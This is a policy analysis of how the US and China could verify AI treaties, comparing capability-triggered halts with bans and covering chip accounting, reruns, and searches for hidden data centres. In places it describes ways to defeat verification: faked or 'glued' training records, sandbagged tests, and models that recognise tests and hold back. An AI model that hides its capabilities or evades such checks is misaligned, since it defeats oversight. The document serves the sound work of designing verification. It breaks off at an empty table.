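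Shlomit Wagman, who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, wants the United States and China to negotiate when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) suggests that they agree on early warning signs. If these showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development steps would slow or pause. Her examples of warning signs include rapid growth in the research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual jumps in chip use.

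Of these signs, only the jump in chip use is likely to leave traces that another government can see from outside. Wagman acknowledges that evaluators inside American companies don't tell the US government whether China is complying. She considers perfect verification impossible and would settle for making cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

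### Six facts about every run

Whichever version states adopt, a halt that starts with a test requires inspectors to establish six things about every frontier training run:

1. The state declared the run.
2. The model that testers examined is the model that the run produced.
3. They tested it at the right moment.
4. They made a serious effort to bring out what it can do.
5. They read the result correctly against the trigger.
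6. Work stopped after a positive result.

Most of the verification measures that Scholefield and colleagues list, such as tracking chips and inspecting data centres, concern hardware. These measures help to show that a state declared its runs and that work stopped. States would depend on the testers for the four facts in between.

A hypothetical treaty requires states to declare every run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Testers examine the model after each 10²⁶ FLOP, and development stops if it can complete half of 200 AI research tasks. A developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s. At 50% utilisation the site does about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so the run takes 116 days, with a test roughly every 23 days.

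The state declares the site, the chips and the planned total. Inspectors count the chips and compare the hours the chips ran with the FLOP the developer reports. An error of 2% in the records is enough to hide a second run just over the 10²⁵ FLOP line, because that run would take this site 2.3 days, or 2% of the time the declared run takes. Runs at undeclared sites are a separate problem.

On day 69 the developer hands over a copy of the model for its third test. Inspectors can calculate a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single parameter, and later confirm that the developer stored the same file. The hash doesn't show that the file came from the declared run, because the developer could have trained a weaker model separately and submitted that instead. To rule this out, inspectors could record hashes throughout the run and repeat a few randomly chosen hours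 of training, checking that it leads from one saved copy to the next. Chips don't always reproduce a calculation exactly, so the parties would have to agree how large a difference to tolerate, and a developer who cheated carefully would try to stay within that limit.

Testing on scheduled dates leaves gaps. If the model gains the ability on day 70, the developer has about 22 days to use it before the next test, and the site does almost another 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. Post-training can also add abilities after the last scheduled test, so testers would need to return when post-training is finished. Under Amodei's legislative principles, companies would assess risk before they train a model or use it internally, which is earlier than a test before public release.

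Suppose a model given simple instructions completes 62 of the 200 tasks, or 31%. After testers spend a week giving it better tools and training it on similar problems, it completes 104, or 52%. An inspector who saw only the first score would have no reason for concern. The treaty therefore has to regulate testing effort as well as scores, for instance by fixing how many hours specialists spend, how many attempts the model gets at each task, and whether testers may train it further.

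It also matters who runs the tests. Scholefield and colleagues note that developers know their models best and claim to get better performance out of them, but have a conflict of interest because the tests may show that their product is dangerous. Public testers lack that conflict, but the most revealing tests require security clearances and deep access, so a public institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Other governments would then have to accept its results. Britain and the United States could do this, but the United States and China would each have to trust the other's report on whether its own models had triggered a halt.

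A result of 52% is above the 50% trigger, but only just. With 200 tasks, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is about seven points either way, if success on one task is independent of success on the others. The treaty has to say who gets the benefit of the doubt:

| Rule for reading the score | Score that starts the halt |
|---|---|
| Stop unless testers are confident that the model is below 50% | About 43% |
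| Stop if the measured score reaches 50% | 50% |
| Stop only if testers are confident that the model is above 50% | About 57% |

The hypothetical model would trigger a halt under the first two rules but not under the third. Researchers already disagree about which rule to use. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide positive evidence that it is safe. Miotti and Wasil would ideally require developers to explain fully how their systems reach conclusions, but they concede that developers cannot yet do so.

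If the treaty copies the hypothetical clause in the first section, the developer's government now has three days to notify the others. At full speed, the site does 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, more than the treaty's threshold for a declaration. The government may find out only if the developer tells it. The Institute for Progress points out that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose that a model it was using internally had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

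The proposals differ on whose work must then stop. If the halt covers only the tested model, inspectors can concentrate on one developer, but its rivals carry on and it loses its lead because it tested honestly. If the halt covers every developer, nobody gains from another's bad result, but inspectors face the same work as under a ban. In either case, inspectors must also make sure that the tested model's developer isn't using it to do AI research, since that is the ability the test found.

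### When one check fails

The main objection to this scheme is that a single failure can defeat it. Suppose inspectors are 95% reliable on each of the six facts and their errors are independent. The chance that they get all six right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so they would mishandle roughly one dangerous run in four. Even at 99% reliability on each, they would mishandle about one in seventeen. An error matters only when the model has the capability, but the agreement exists to deal with those runs.

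This calculation covers only honest mistakes. A state that wants to cheat needs to defeat only the weakest of the six checks. It may prefer to submit a weaker model or have its testers make little effort, because a satellite couldn't detect either.

Supporters reply that the parties can set the trigger well below the level they fear and test repeatedly as a model approaches that level, so they need not wait for one decisive test. Suppose the parties to the imaginary treaty think a model becomes dangerous when it completes 80% of the tasks, and scores rise by ten points a month. A trigger at 50% then leaves three months, enough for about four tests. If each test has a 30% chance of missing a model that is over the trigger, and the misses are independent, the chance that all four miss it is less than 1%.

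Repeated testing protects well against bad luck but poorly against a mistake that all the testers share, such as not knowing a technique that would bring out the ability, or not noticing that the model recognises tests and holds back. In that case the fourth test adds almost nothing to the first, and the chance of a miss stays near 30%. A safety margin also gives less time to respond if progress speeds up. At 30 points a month, a score rises from 50% to 80% in one month, which leaves time for one test and perhaps none to act on the result. AI research is the capability most likely to cause such a jump, so a trigger based on it needs the widest margin. The case for relying on repeated tests and a margin therefore depends largely on evidence about how reliable and timely real tests are.

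Other evidence can reveal capabilities that a test misses. Evaluators who work inside a company might notice that its staff have handed their research over to a model even though its official score is low. The security and governance audits that Scholefield and colleagues would also require could catch a developer that misreports its work. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that tests and audits have had any real force so far. If companies limit the access of evaluators they invited, a government is unlikely to give more access to evaluators from a rival state.

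Developers may also adapt to whatever the test measures. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies when states should loosen a compute limit, and expects companies with money at stake to work towards meeting the conditions for loosening it, whatever the purpose of those conditions. Under a halt, companies would have the same reason to stay below the trigger. They could, for example, train a model to do badly at the kinds of task on the test while keeping the rest of its research ability intact. Testers can keep the tasks secret and change them often, but the parties then have to agree that each new set is as difficult as the last.

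Finke also finds that the more accurately a condition captures the real level of risk, the harder it generally is to verify beyond dispute. If states believe strongly in both the dangers and the benefits of AI, Finke would give accuracy more weight than verifiability, which favours capability tests over FLOP limits. However, he assumes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Two governments that expect each other to cheat may give verifiability more weight.

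Because verification tools are scarce, researchers at the Institute for Progress think governments wanting a reliable international agreement today would probably have to rely on intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. They want CAISI and industry to develop alternatives before anyone needs them, starting with test sites for monitoring hardware and a data centre that outsiders can fully verify. They also want the US to use its dialogue with China to write joint risk guidelines and prepare ways of checking them.

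## The view that both need the same accounting of AI chips

Some verification researchers think the choice between a ban and a triggered halt matters less than the dispute suggests. They argue that under either agreement, inspectors need a trustworthy account of which AI chips a state has and what they have been used for.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND. It draws on 18 interviews with experts and has not yet been formally peer reviewed. They list rules that states might want to check, such as regular safety tests, disclosure of training compute, limits on military models, and a duty to halt further development or wide deployment of a model while its risks are unmanageable. For all these rules, they say, inspectors mostly face the same problem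 of finding out which models, data and code the chips handled. Inspectors can then run whatever test the rule calls for.

### Four claims, and when each matters

Baker and colleagues adapt the nuclear inspectors' distinction between correctness and completeness. They consider only AI work large enough to take thousands of chips several months. A state is complying if four claims are true: its chips did the work it declared, that work followed the rule, the declared chips did no other large job, and the state has no large undeclared cluster. As with the six checks on a halt, the chance of catching a cheat is roughly the chance of detecting a breach of the claim that is hardest to check.

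| Claim | Blanket ban | Halt, before the trigger | Halt, after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips did the declared work | Needed for every job the ban still allows | Needed for every large run, so that testers get the real model | As under a ban |
| The work kept to the rule | FLOP below the limit, approved methods only | Tests done, and the score below the trigger | No further development, and no AI research by the tested model |
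| Declared chips did no other large job | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| No large undeclared cluster | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Under a capability-triggered halt, training is legal until the trigger, but inspectors still need a full accounting of AI chips from the start, because a hidden training run could produce a model that would have started the halt. Once the halt starts, inspectors can use the same records to identify the sites that have to stop.

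### Checking what a declared data centre did

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Inspectors therefore could not rely on visits alone. They would have to work from records and check that the records are accurate.

The operator first logs the code, data, chips, and start and finish times of every job, along with copies of the model saved during training. It can keep the files and give inspectors only their hashes. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data from a model's use would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running it.

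Inspectors then rerun a sample. Take the 100,000-chip site from the hypothetical treaty, with its 116-day run, and suppose it saves a copy of the model every six minutes. That makes 27,840 intervals. Inspectors pick 100 at random and repeat each one, from its saved copy to the next, with the declared code and data. This takes a million chip-hours, or 0.36% of the original run, which a cluster of 5,000 H100s could do in a little over eight days. If the operator faked 5% of the intervals, the chance that the sample includes at least one fake is

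1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

If it faked 1%, the chance falls to 63%.

Sampling works much less well against a false record that affects only one interval. An operator could join the records of two different runs and present them as one, which Baker and colleagues call a "glue-ing" attack. Inspectors can then reproduce every interval except the one at the join, and the sample has about a 1 in 280 chance of including it. Baker and colleagues propose running a low-compute test on every interval, such as a check for abrupt jumps in the parameters. An operator could also write code that ignores the training data and copies in parameters computed earlier. To make this harder, inspectors can require random starting parameters and a random data order, and check that each saved copy of the model has partly memorised the data it has just seen, as it should have if the training was real.

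Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments. Shuffling the data doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data, which is a significant gap because developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the data was generated instead.

Inspectors can confirm that declared jobs are real by rerunning them, but to find jobs missing from the log they have to add up chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so if verified jobs account for 2.3 million, at most 100,000 chip-hours remain for anything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the aim as demonstrating that too few hours are left for a violation.

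An operator can pad this account by claiming that a job took longer than it did, or by declaring code full of pointless operations that it never ran. Power meters help detect this. If the chips draw more power than the declared jobs need, or the jobs look unnecessarily slow, something else may be running. But a chip's useful work can vary from below 1% to around 90% of its peak depending on the job, so no simple formula converts a meter reading into FLOP.

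Inspectors could also check the traffic between chips, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates. They could attach network taps, which copy a random sample of this traffic, and compare the sample with what the declared job should produce. The operator would have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key. Inspecting all of the traffic would require redesigning hardware right next to the chips. Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor attached to each chip that could compare the chip's memory with the declared job. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

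A cruder option is for operators to limit the traffic by dividing a hall into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The slow links could carry users' questions and the chips' answers, but not the updates that a large training run needs. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

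The most revealing records would come from the chips themselves, through on-chip attestation. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could log each job and sign the log with a secret key inside the chip, and inspectors would receive a certificate of which code and data produced a given model. But the state under inspection owns the chips and may have designed them. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these security technologies. Makers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

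Rerunning a job or testing a model means handling the developer's secrets, so it needs to happen in a place that neither side can abuse. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting state supplies, guards and operates the machines, so it can trust that the results are genuine. The inspected state controls all communication out of the building and checks people as they leave. Ideally only the agreed answer gets out. It can be as short as yes or no, though rivals may still argue about how much it reveals.

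### How much of this exists

| Technique | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras, powering off | Inspectors could start almost at once | Permission to enter |
| Logs and reruns | Limited experiments and a pilot under construction | Proof against faked records |
| Network taps and limits | Taps in the same pilot; limits need minor changes | Taps that see all traffic |
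| Power and other sensors | Ordinary meters | A reliable way to infer FLOP |
| On-chip attestation | Commercial versions on H100 and Blackwell chips | Security against the state that holds the chips |
| Jointly trusted data centre | Designs | The building, and both sides' approval of it |

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of their approaches first needed years of research. Some of that research has begun. The hardware firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published in summer 2026, that it is building a pilot system for reruns, with network taps, on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to break the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in the field's success. The pilots are also small, since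 a rack holds dozens of chips, and neither company claims to have checked a whole data centre.

Some chips already on sale support confidential computing, which lets a program run on encrypted data so that even the machine's owner can't read it. An article in Lawfare argues that this is probably good enough to begin with. It cites a pilot by the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, and says companies could use the same approach at scale today. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a well-resourced state. Both views can be right, because Anthropic and the British institute were cooperating, whereas a state that wanted to cheat would have the chips in its own laboratory and could spend months attacking them.

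### Six layers

Because every technique has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues propose combining them in six layers, each of which could in principle check all four claims on its own. Three are technical: security features on the chips, network taps, and sensors together with reruns. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

The layers that depend on people are nearly ready, since they need no new hardware. They work because a violation of this size would involve many people, any of whom might talk. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. A violator could probably evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on problems that Baker and colleagues list.

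If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and the misses were independent, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. But the misses wouldn't be fully independent, because a state could weaken all three layers that rely on people by giving the work to a small team under close surveillance. If those three failed or succeeded together, the chance of a miss would rise to about 6%. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state could do this, and that AI may shrink the teams by doing more of the engineering. Smaller teams would be a problem for a halt that starts when AI can automate AI research, because whistleblowers would be scarcest after that trigger.

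### How soon the accounting could be ready

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues looked for verification methods that would still work under pessimistic conditions. They assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, that better algorithms may rapidly raise what a given amount of compute can do, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail.

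Under these assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort, or "within a few years", as they say elsewhere. The scheme they describe needs special-purpose verification hardware inside data centres and a data centre that both sides have verified, which would run computations without exposing private data. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years.

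The estimate is a considered judgement by people who know the field, but nobody has built the system to test it. Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford and RAND reports, and Scher is an author of both the Oxford report and MIRI's work, so agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, is a newer paper by a mostly different group of Chinese and Western researchers. It examines how governments can turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections and interviews would most naturally count as oversight, signed records and reruns as proof, and taps or a jointly trusted data centre as infrastructure. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms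 vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and discussions with governments and companies. They are less encouraging than the Oxford report about when verification could be ready.

Amodo gives three examples of claims to verify: that certain chips do only inference, that a model in use is the same one that passed agreed tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. A ban could rely largely on the first claim, while a halt needs the second. Both need the third for any training they still allow. Equipment for checking one claim would often work for the others, but some tools work for only one, so Amodo asks governments and companies to say which claims they need most.

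### A pause that rests on audited clusters

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, shows how a pause at a capability level might use this accounting. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as, at its most basic, an arms control deal under which neither country has to fear that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

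According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a brief summary, the two governments would track 98.5% of chips at audited data centres called "whitesites". AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s, then pause in the middle of the decade, when models reached the level of human geniuses, so that researchers could work on making them safe. The plan allows one to two years to develop the verification technology and assumes a state would need about ten years to assemble enough untrackable computing power to matter. On that schedule, auditors would have been counting chips for years before the pause, so the parties wouldn't have to set up the accounting when it was triggered.

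Even if verifiers accounted for 98.5% of AI chips, 15,000 of every million H100-equivalents would be missing. At 50% utilisation, those chips could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, which is 24 times a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues for stopping late, much as Amodei does. A well-run five-year slowdown at the right level of capability might reduce the risk of an AI takeover far more than a ten-year pause at a low level. A pause that comes too early could do harm by using up political support while computing power accumulates. Verification also gets harder, since inspectors have more chips to track by the time the pause ends. But the argument assumes that someone can tell which level is right, and no one can determine that from chip records.

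Some readers think the accounting is the strong part of the plan. The website Algorism praises the plan for not assuming good faith and calls it the best blueprint anyone has published, but says its weakest point is conduct rather than technology. The plan has a fallback if a party withdraws. Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* describes it as "mutually assured compute destruction", in which data centres would be arranged so that the parties could disable or destroy the relevant chips before either side could use them to race ahead.

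### What is left over for each side

Both need much of the same accounting, but a strict ban could do without a large part of it. Baker and colleagues note that checking a cap on how much computing power a state may own requires only one of their four claims, that there is no large undeclared cluster. Nobody has to know what the chips are doing. A ban that required every declared AI chip to be switched off would be almost as simple to check, without logs, reruns or a jointly trusted data centre. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) rely on a similar idea in their pause button, which would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to computing power.

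A halt has no such shortcut before its trigger, because development is legal and the chips have to run. Inspectors need a full account of every large run, and then they have to test the model. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties in certifying a test: confirming that it is the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having a test that works. The chip mechanisms help with the first two. The test can run in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, and inspectors can confirm that the model's code and parameters match those in training or use.

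Accounting for chips does not improve the tests of AI capabilities, and MIRI wrote in 2026 that those capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them. Trained auditors are also scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rapid growth in their number, and for graded "AI Assurance Levels" that would make clear what each kind of audit can and cannot establish.

The ban loses much of its advantage once it allows exceptions, as MIRI's does for existing models and mid-sized training runs. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s spends the year serving an old model to customers. It could do a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five and a half hours, so inspectors relying on accounting alone would have to explain more than 99.9% of its work:

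| Limit on a training run | Share of the site's yearly work that reaches it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.06% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.6% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 63% |

Baker and colleagues expect devices outside the chip to have significant margins of error, so these devices are unlikely to be precise enough for the lower limits. Slow links between groups of 128 chips would help, but a single group could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months. MIRI proposes switching off any chips that inspectors are unsure about, which would probably affect many large sites in the early years. Fairly rough accounting would be enough for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

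Rough accounting can also be enough before a halt is triggered, as long as dangerous models take a lot of compute. If a model needs about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach the trigger, inspectors could lose track of 10% of the site's yearly work, or 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and still not miss a run of that size. They can tolerate less error from the day of the trigger, because the developer then has the model and might improve it with a modest amount of post-training or run it to do research. Baker and colleagues think most of their layers would struggle to catch small-scale use of a frontier model, because a few people could manage it and it could fall within the sensors' margin of error. Only on-chip records and network taps might reveal it. Inspectors therefore need their best instruments once a halt is triggered, whereas they might have managed with worse ones at that point under MIRI's ban, if it had come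 early enough.

The parties to a halt could also respond to a trigger by turning everything off and sorting out the records later. Baker and colleagues list such a precautionary pause as one possible response to suspected cheating, an emergency measure with a high economic cost. If businesses and public services keep adopting AI, a shutdown in the 2030s would disrupt far more than one today. Governments would then be more tempted to grant exceptions, and each exception would require detailed accounting again. A ban would cause the disruption earlier, when it is smaller, but countries would have to accept it without a test result to justify it.

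Negotiators may end up choosing the limits they can check. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the talks before the 1963 nuclear test ban failed to produce a comprehensive treaty, and the treaty that governments signed left out underground tests, which required intrusive verification. By analogy, the United States and China might agree to limit very large training runs, which they can check with chip counts and rough accounting, and leave out capability tests or smaller runs. Powering off declared chips would be the easiest measure to confirm, but it would make undeclared chips more valuable to their owners, because everyone else would have stopped.

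## Whether undeclared data centres can be found

Even a perfect account of declared chips gives inspectors no information about a data centre that a state never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must control any facility with enough capacity to break the agreement. Under this principle, inspectors have to stop monitored sites from doing prohibited work, make sure that newly made chips go to monitored sites, and find the chips that people already own.

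For each problem, Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a facility can be before the available methods stop working. They conclude that the search for existing chips fails first. At a known site, inspectors monitor chips one by one, so a lower compute limit makes their work more expensive but still possible. An undeclared site has to be detected through its heat, power use, staff or paperwork, and a smaller site has less of all of these.

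### What the sales records show

The research organisation Epoch AI uses company accounts and analysts' reports to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. Using its data, Koopmanschap and Barten trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Chinese owners hold 1.12 million, and a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers holds 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research would trace much of this remainder and leave about a million chips unexplained, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

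Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of AI chips, partly because it includes only sites that public sources can confirm. Its methods work well on the sites it covers. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses satellite images, regulatory filings and a model of cooling equipment to estimate that one Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computers. Epoch AI acknowledges that it will miss some obscure sites, and that data centres below 100 MW could add up to significant computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Governments could find most of the rest by asking owners where they are, since five American companies own an estimated 70% or more of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

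The bound of a million chips is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mostly counts a chip when its maker records the sale, and the first customer may be a firm that assembles servers for someone else. Its figures for China also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total. *AI Chip Owners* presumably still lists some of those chips under their first buyers, so even a chip with a listed owner may be somewhere else.

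A researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under MIRI's proposed agreement, but adds that nobody knows. The median estimate of smuggled chips is already above that range. However, many of those chips are probably in commercial data centres that the Chinese government could declare if it signed an agreement, though it would have to admit how the chips got there.

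### What satellites and power records show

Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat and normally needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, even though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of towers stands out. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and a facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

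The main evidence for a detection limit near 10 MW is an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. However, a classifier that caught half of such small sites would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure depends on this single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to see more.

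Power records help less because smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also draw a steady load day and night, as data centres do. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 MW. An investigator could use the records to shorten a list of suspects but would need other evidence to identify an AI site. The utility also has to cooperate, just as surveillance aircraft need access to the airspace.

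The number of sites to inspect grows quickly as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At ten visits a week, inspectors would need up to about two and a half years to cover the sites above 10 MW and up to 58 years to cover those above 0.1 MW. Neither count includes buildings that their owners don't call data centres.

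All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state might be hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors can rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect the largest to be hard to conceal. Baker and colleagues suggest also checking records from companies that supply other specialised data-centre parts, and inspecting suspect buildings at short notice. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could also help.

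A site under the 10 MW limit can also hold more computing power each year, because chips become more efficient. The Omaha site has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Epoch AI projects about 2,300 there by the third quarter of 2028. At that density, a site just under 10 MW would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents. The projected increase roughly matches the 1.6-fold annual gain in performance per watt that Scher and Thiergart cite.

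### What a site just below the limit could train

Whether a detection limit of 10,000 H100s is good enough depends on the compute limit in the agreement. At 50% utilisation, a site of that size does 5 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. It therefore takes

10²⁴ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁸) = 2 × 10⁵ seconds, or about 2.3 days

to finish a run at MIRI's limit, and

10²⁷ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁸) = 2 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 6.3 years

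to finish one at the limit in *A Narrow Path*.

| Undeclared site | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 7.6 months | 6.3 years | 630 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 23 days | 7.6 months | 63 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 7.6 months |

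With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, satellites would be the main way to find undeclared data centres. A violator who wanted to finish within a year would need more than 60,000 H100s, and a site that large is well above the size at which Clymer's classifier worked. Inspectors would have months or years to notice it and request a visit.

If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer can exceed it in under eight months with a hundred chips in a container, which satellites won't reveal. Even a site that satellites can see could finish a prohibited training run before anyone had analysed the next image, so inspectors would have to rely on knowing where the chips went.

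### Counting chips at the factory

Inspectors can follow a new chip from the factory to a data centre, whether that data centre holds 100 chips or 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors track each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. Under their proposal, states would by default refuse transfers outside the monitored sites, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track.

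They think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. MIRI suggests cameras and spot checks at the factories, with inspectors counting components at several stages and confirming that defective parts are thrown away. A factory that diverted chips would then have to falsify several counts consistently. If tracking broke down, states could stop production altogether, which is drastic but possible with so few factories.

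Another reason tracking matters more than satellites is that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors only have to search for hidden chips once, when the agreement begins. The hidden stock can't grow after that, and it should shrink as chips wear out, although MIRI knows of no good estimate of how long that takes. Without tracking, a state could restock a hidden site every year, and a search that found nothing would soon be out of date.

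Barnett (2026), in another MIRI paper, *The Closing Window*, also expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold. He warns that states which see a ban coming might stockpile chips. Even without stockpiling, delay makes the one-time search harder because the world's stock of chips keeps growing. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the stock had passed 15 million H100 equivalents, and Koopmanschap and Barten use a newer count of 20.2 million. Part of the difference may come from how Epoch AI counted.

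Chinese chip production is the main gap, since closing it would require China to let foreigners into its factories. It is also uncertain how much compute China already has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls its title question unanswered and tries to answer it in two ways, by counting the chips China could have obtained and by working out how many its models would need. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't address consumer graphics cards or how the United States and China would confirm that each is enforcing the rules at home.

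### How fast the limit wears away

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. They call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the FLOP needed to train a model to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months.

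Estimates for language models are higher and vary widely. A 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year. It covered mainly pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about six times. They first put 179 models on a single capability scale using scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

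C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C the same while b rises by that much, log F has to fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, so the compute needed falls by a factor of

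exp(1.77) ≈ 6.

The result is sensitive to k. Using only the LLaMA 3.1 models gives a factor of about 20, and estimates across the three families range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure for a narrower question, how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each capability level, the author fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with the least compute. The median slope is a 16-fold fall per year, and an average that weights the levels by the author's judgement is 60-fold. For the following year, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

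Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy." The reviewer worked on some of the studies, so the review is not independent. All the methods rely on scarce data about training compute and on benchmarks that developers may train their models to do well on.

The table applies these rates to two fixed limits for two years. The last column uses the four-year margin from the earlier comparison of proposals. With that margin, negotiators could ignore clusters below 16,000 H100s if the limit was 10²⁷.

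| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over two years | A 10²⁴ limit must drop to | A 10²⁷ limit must drop to | Largest cluster to ignore under the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
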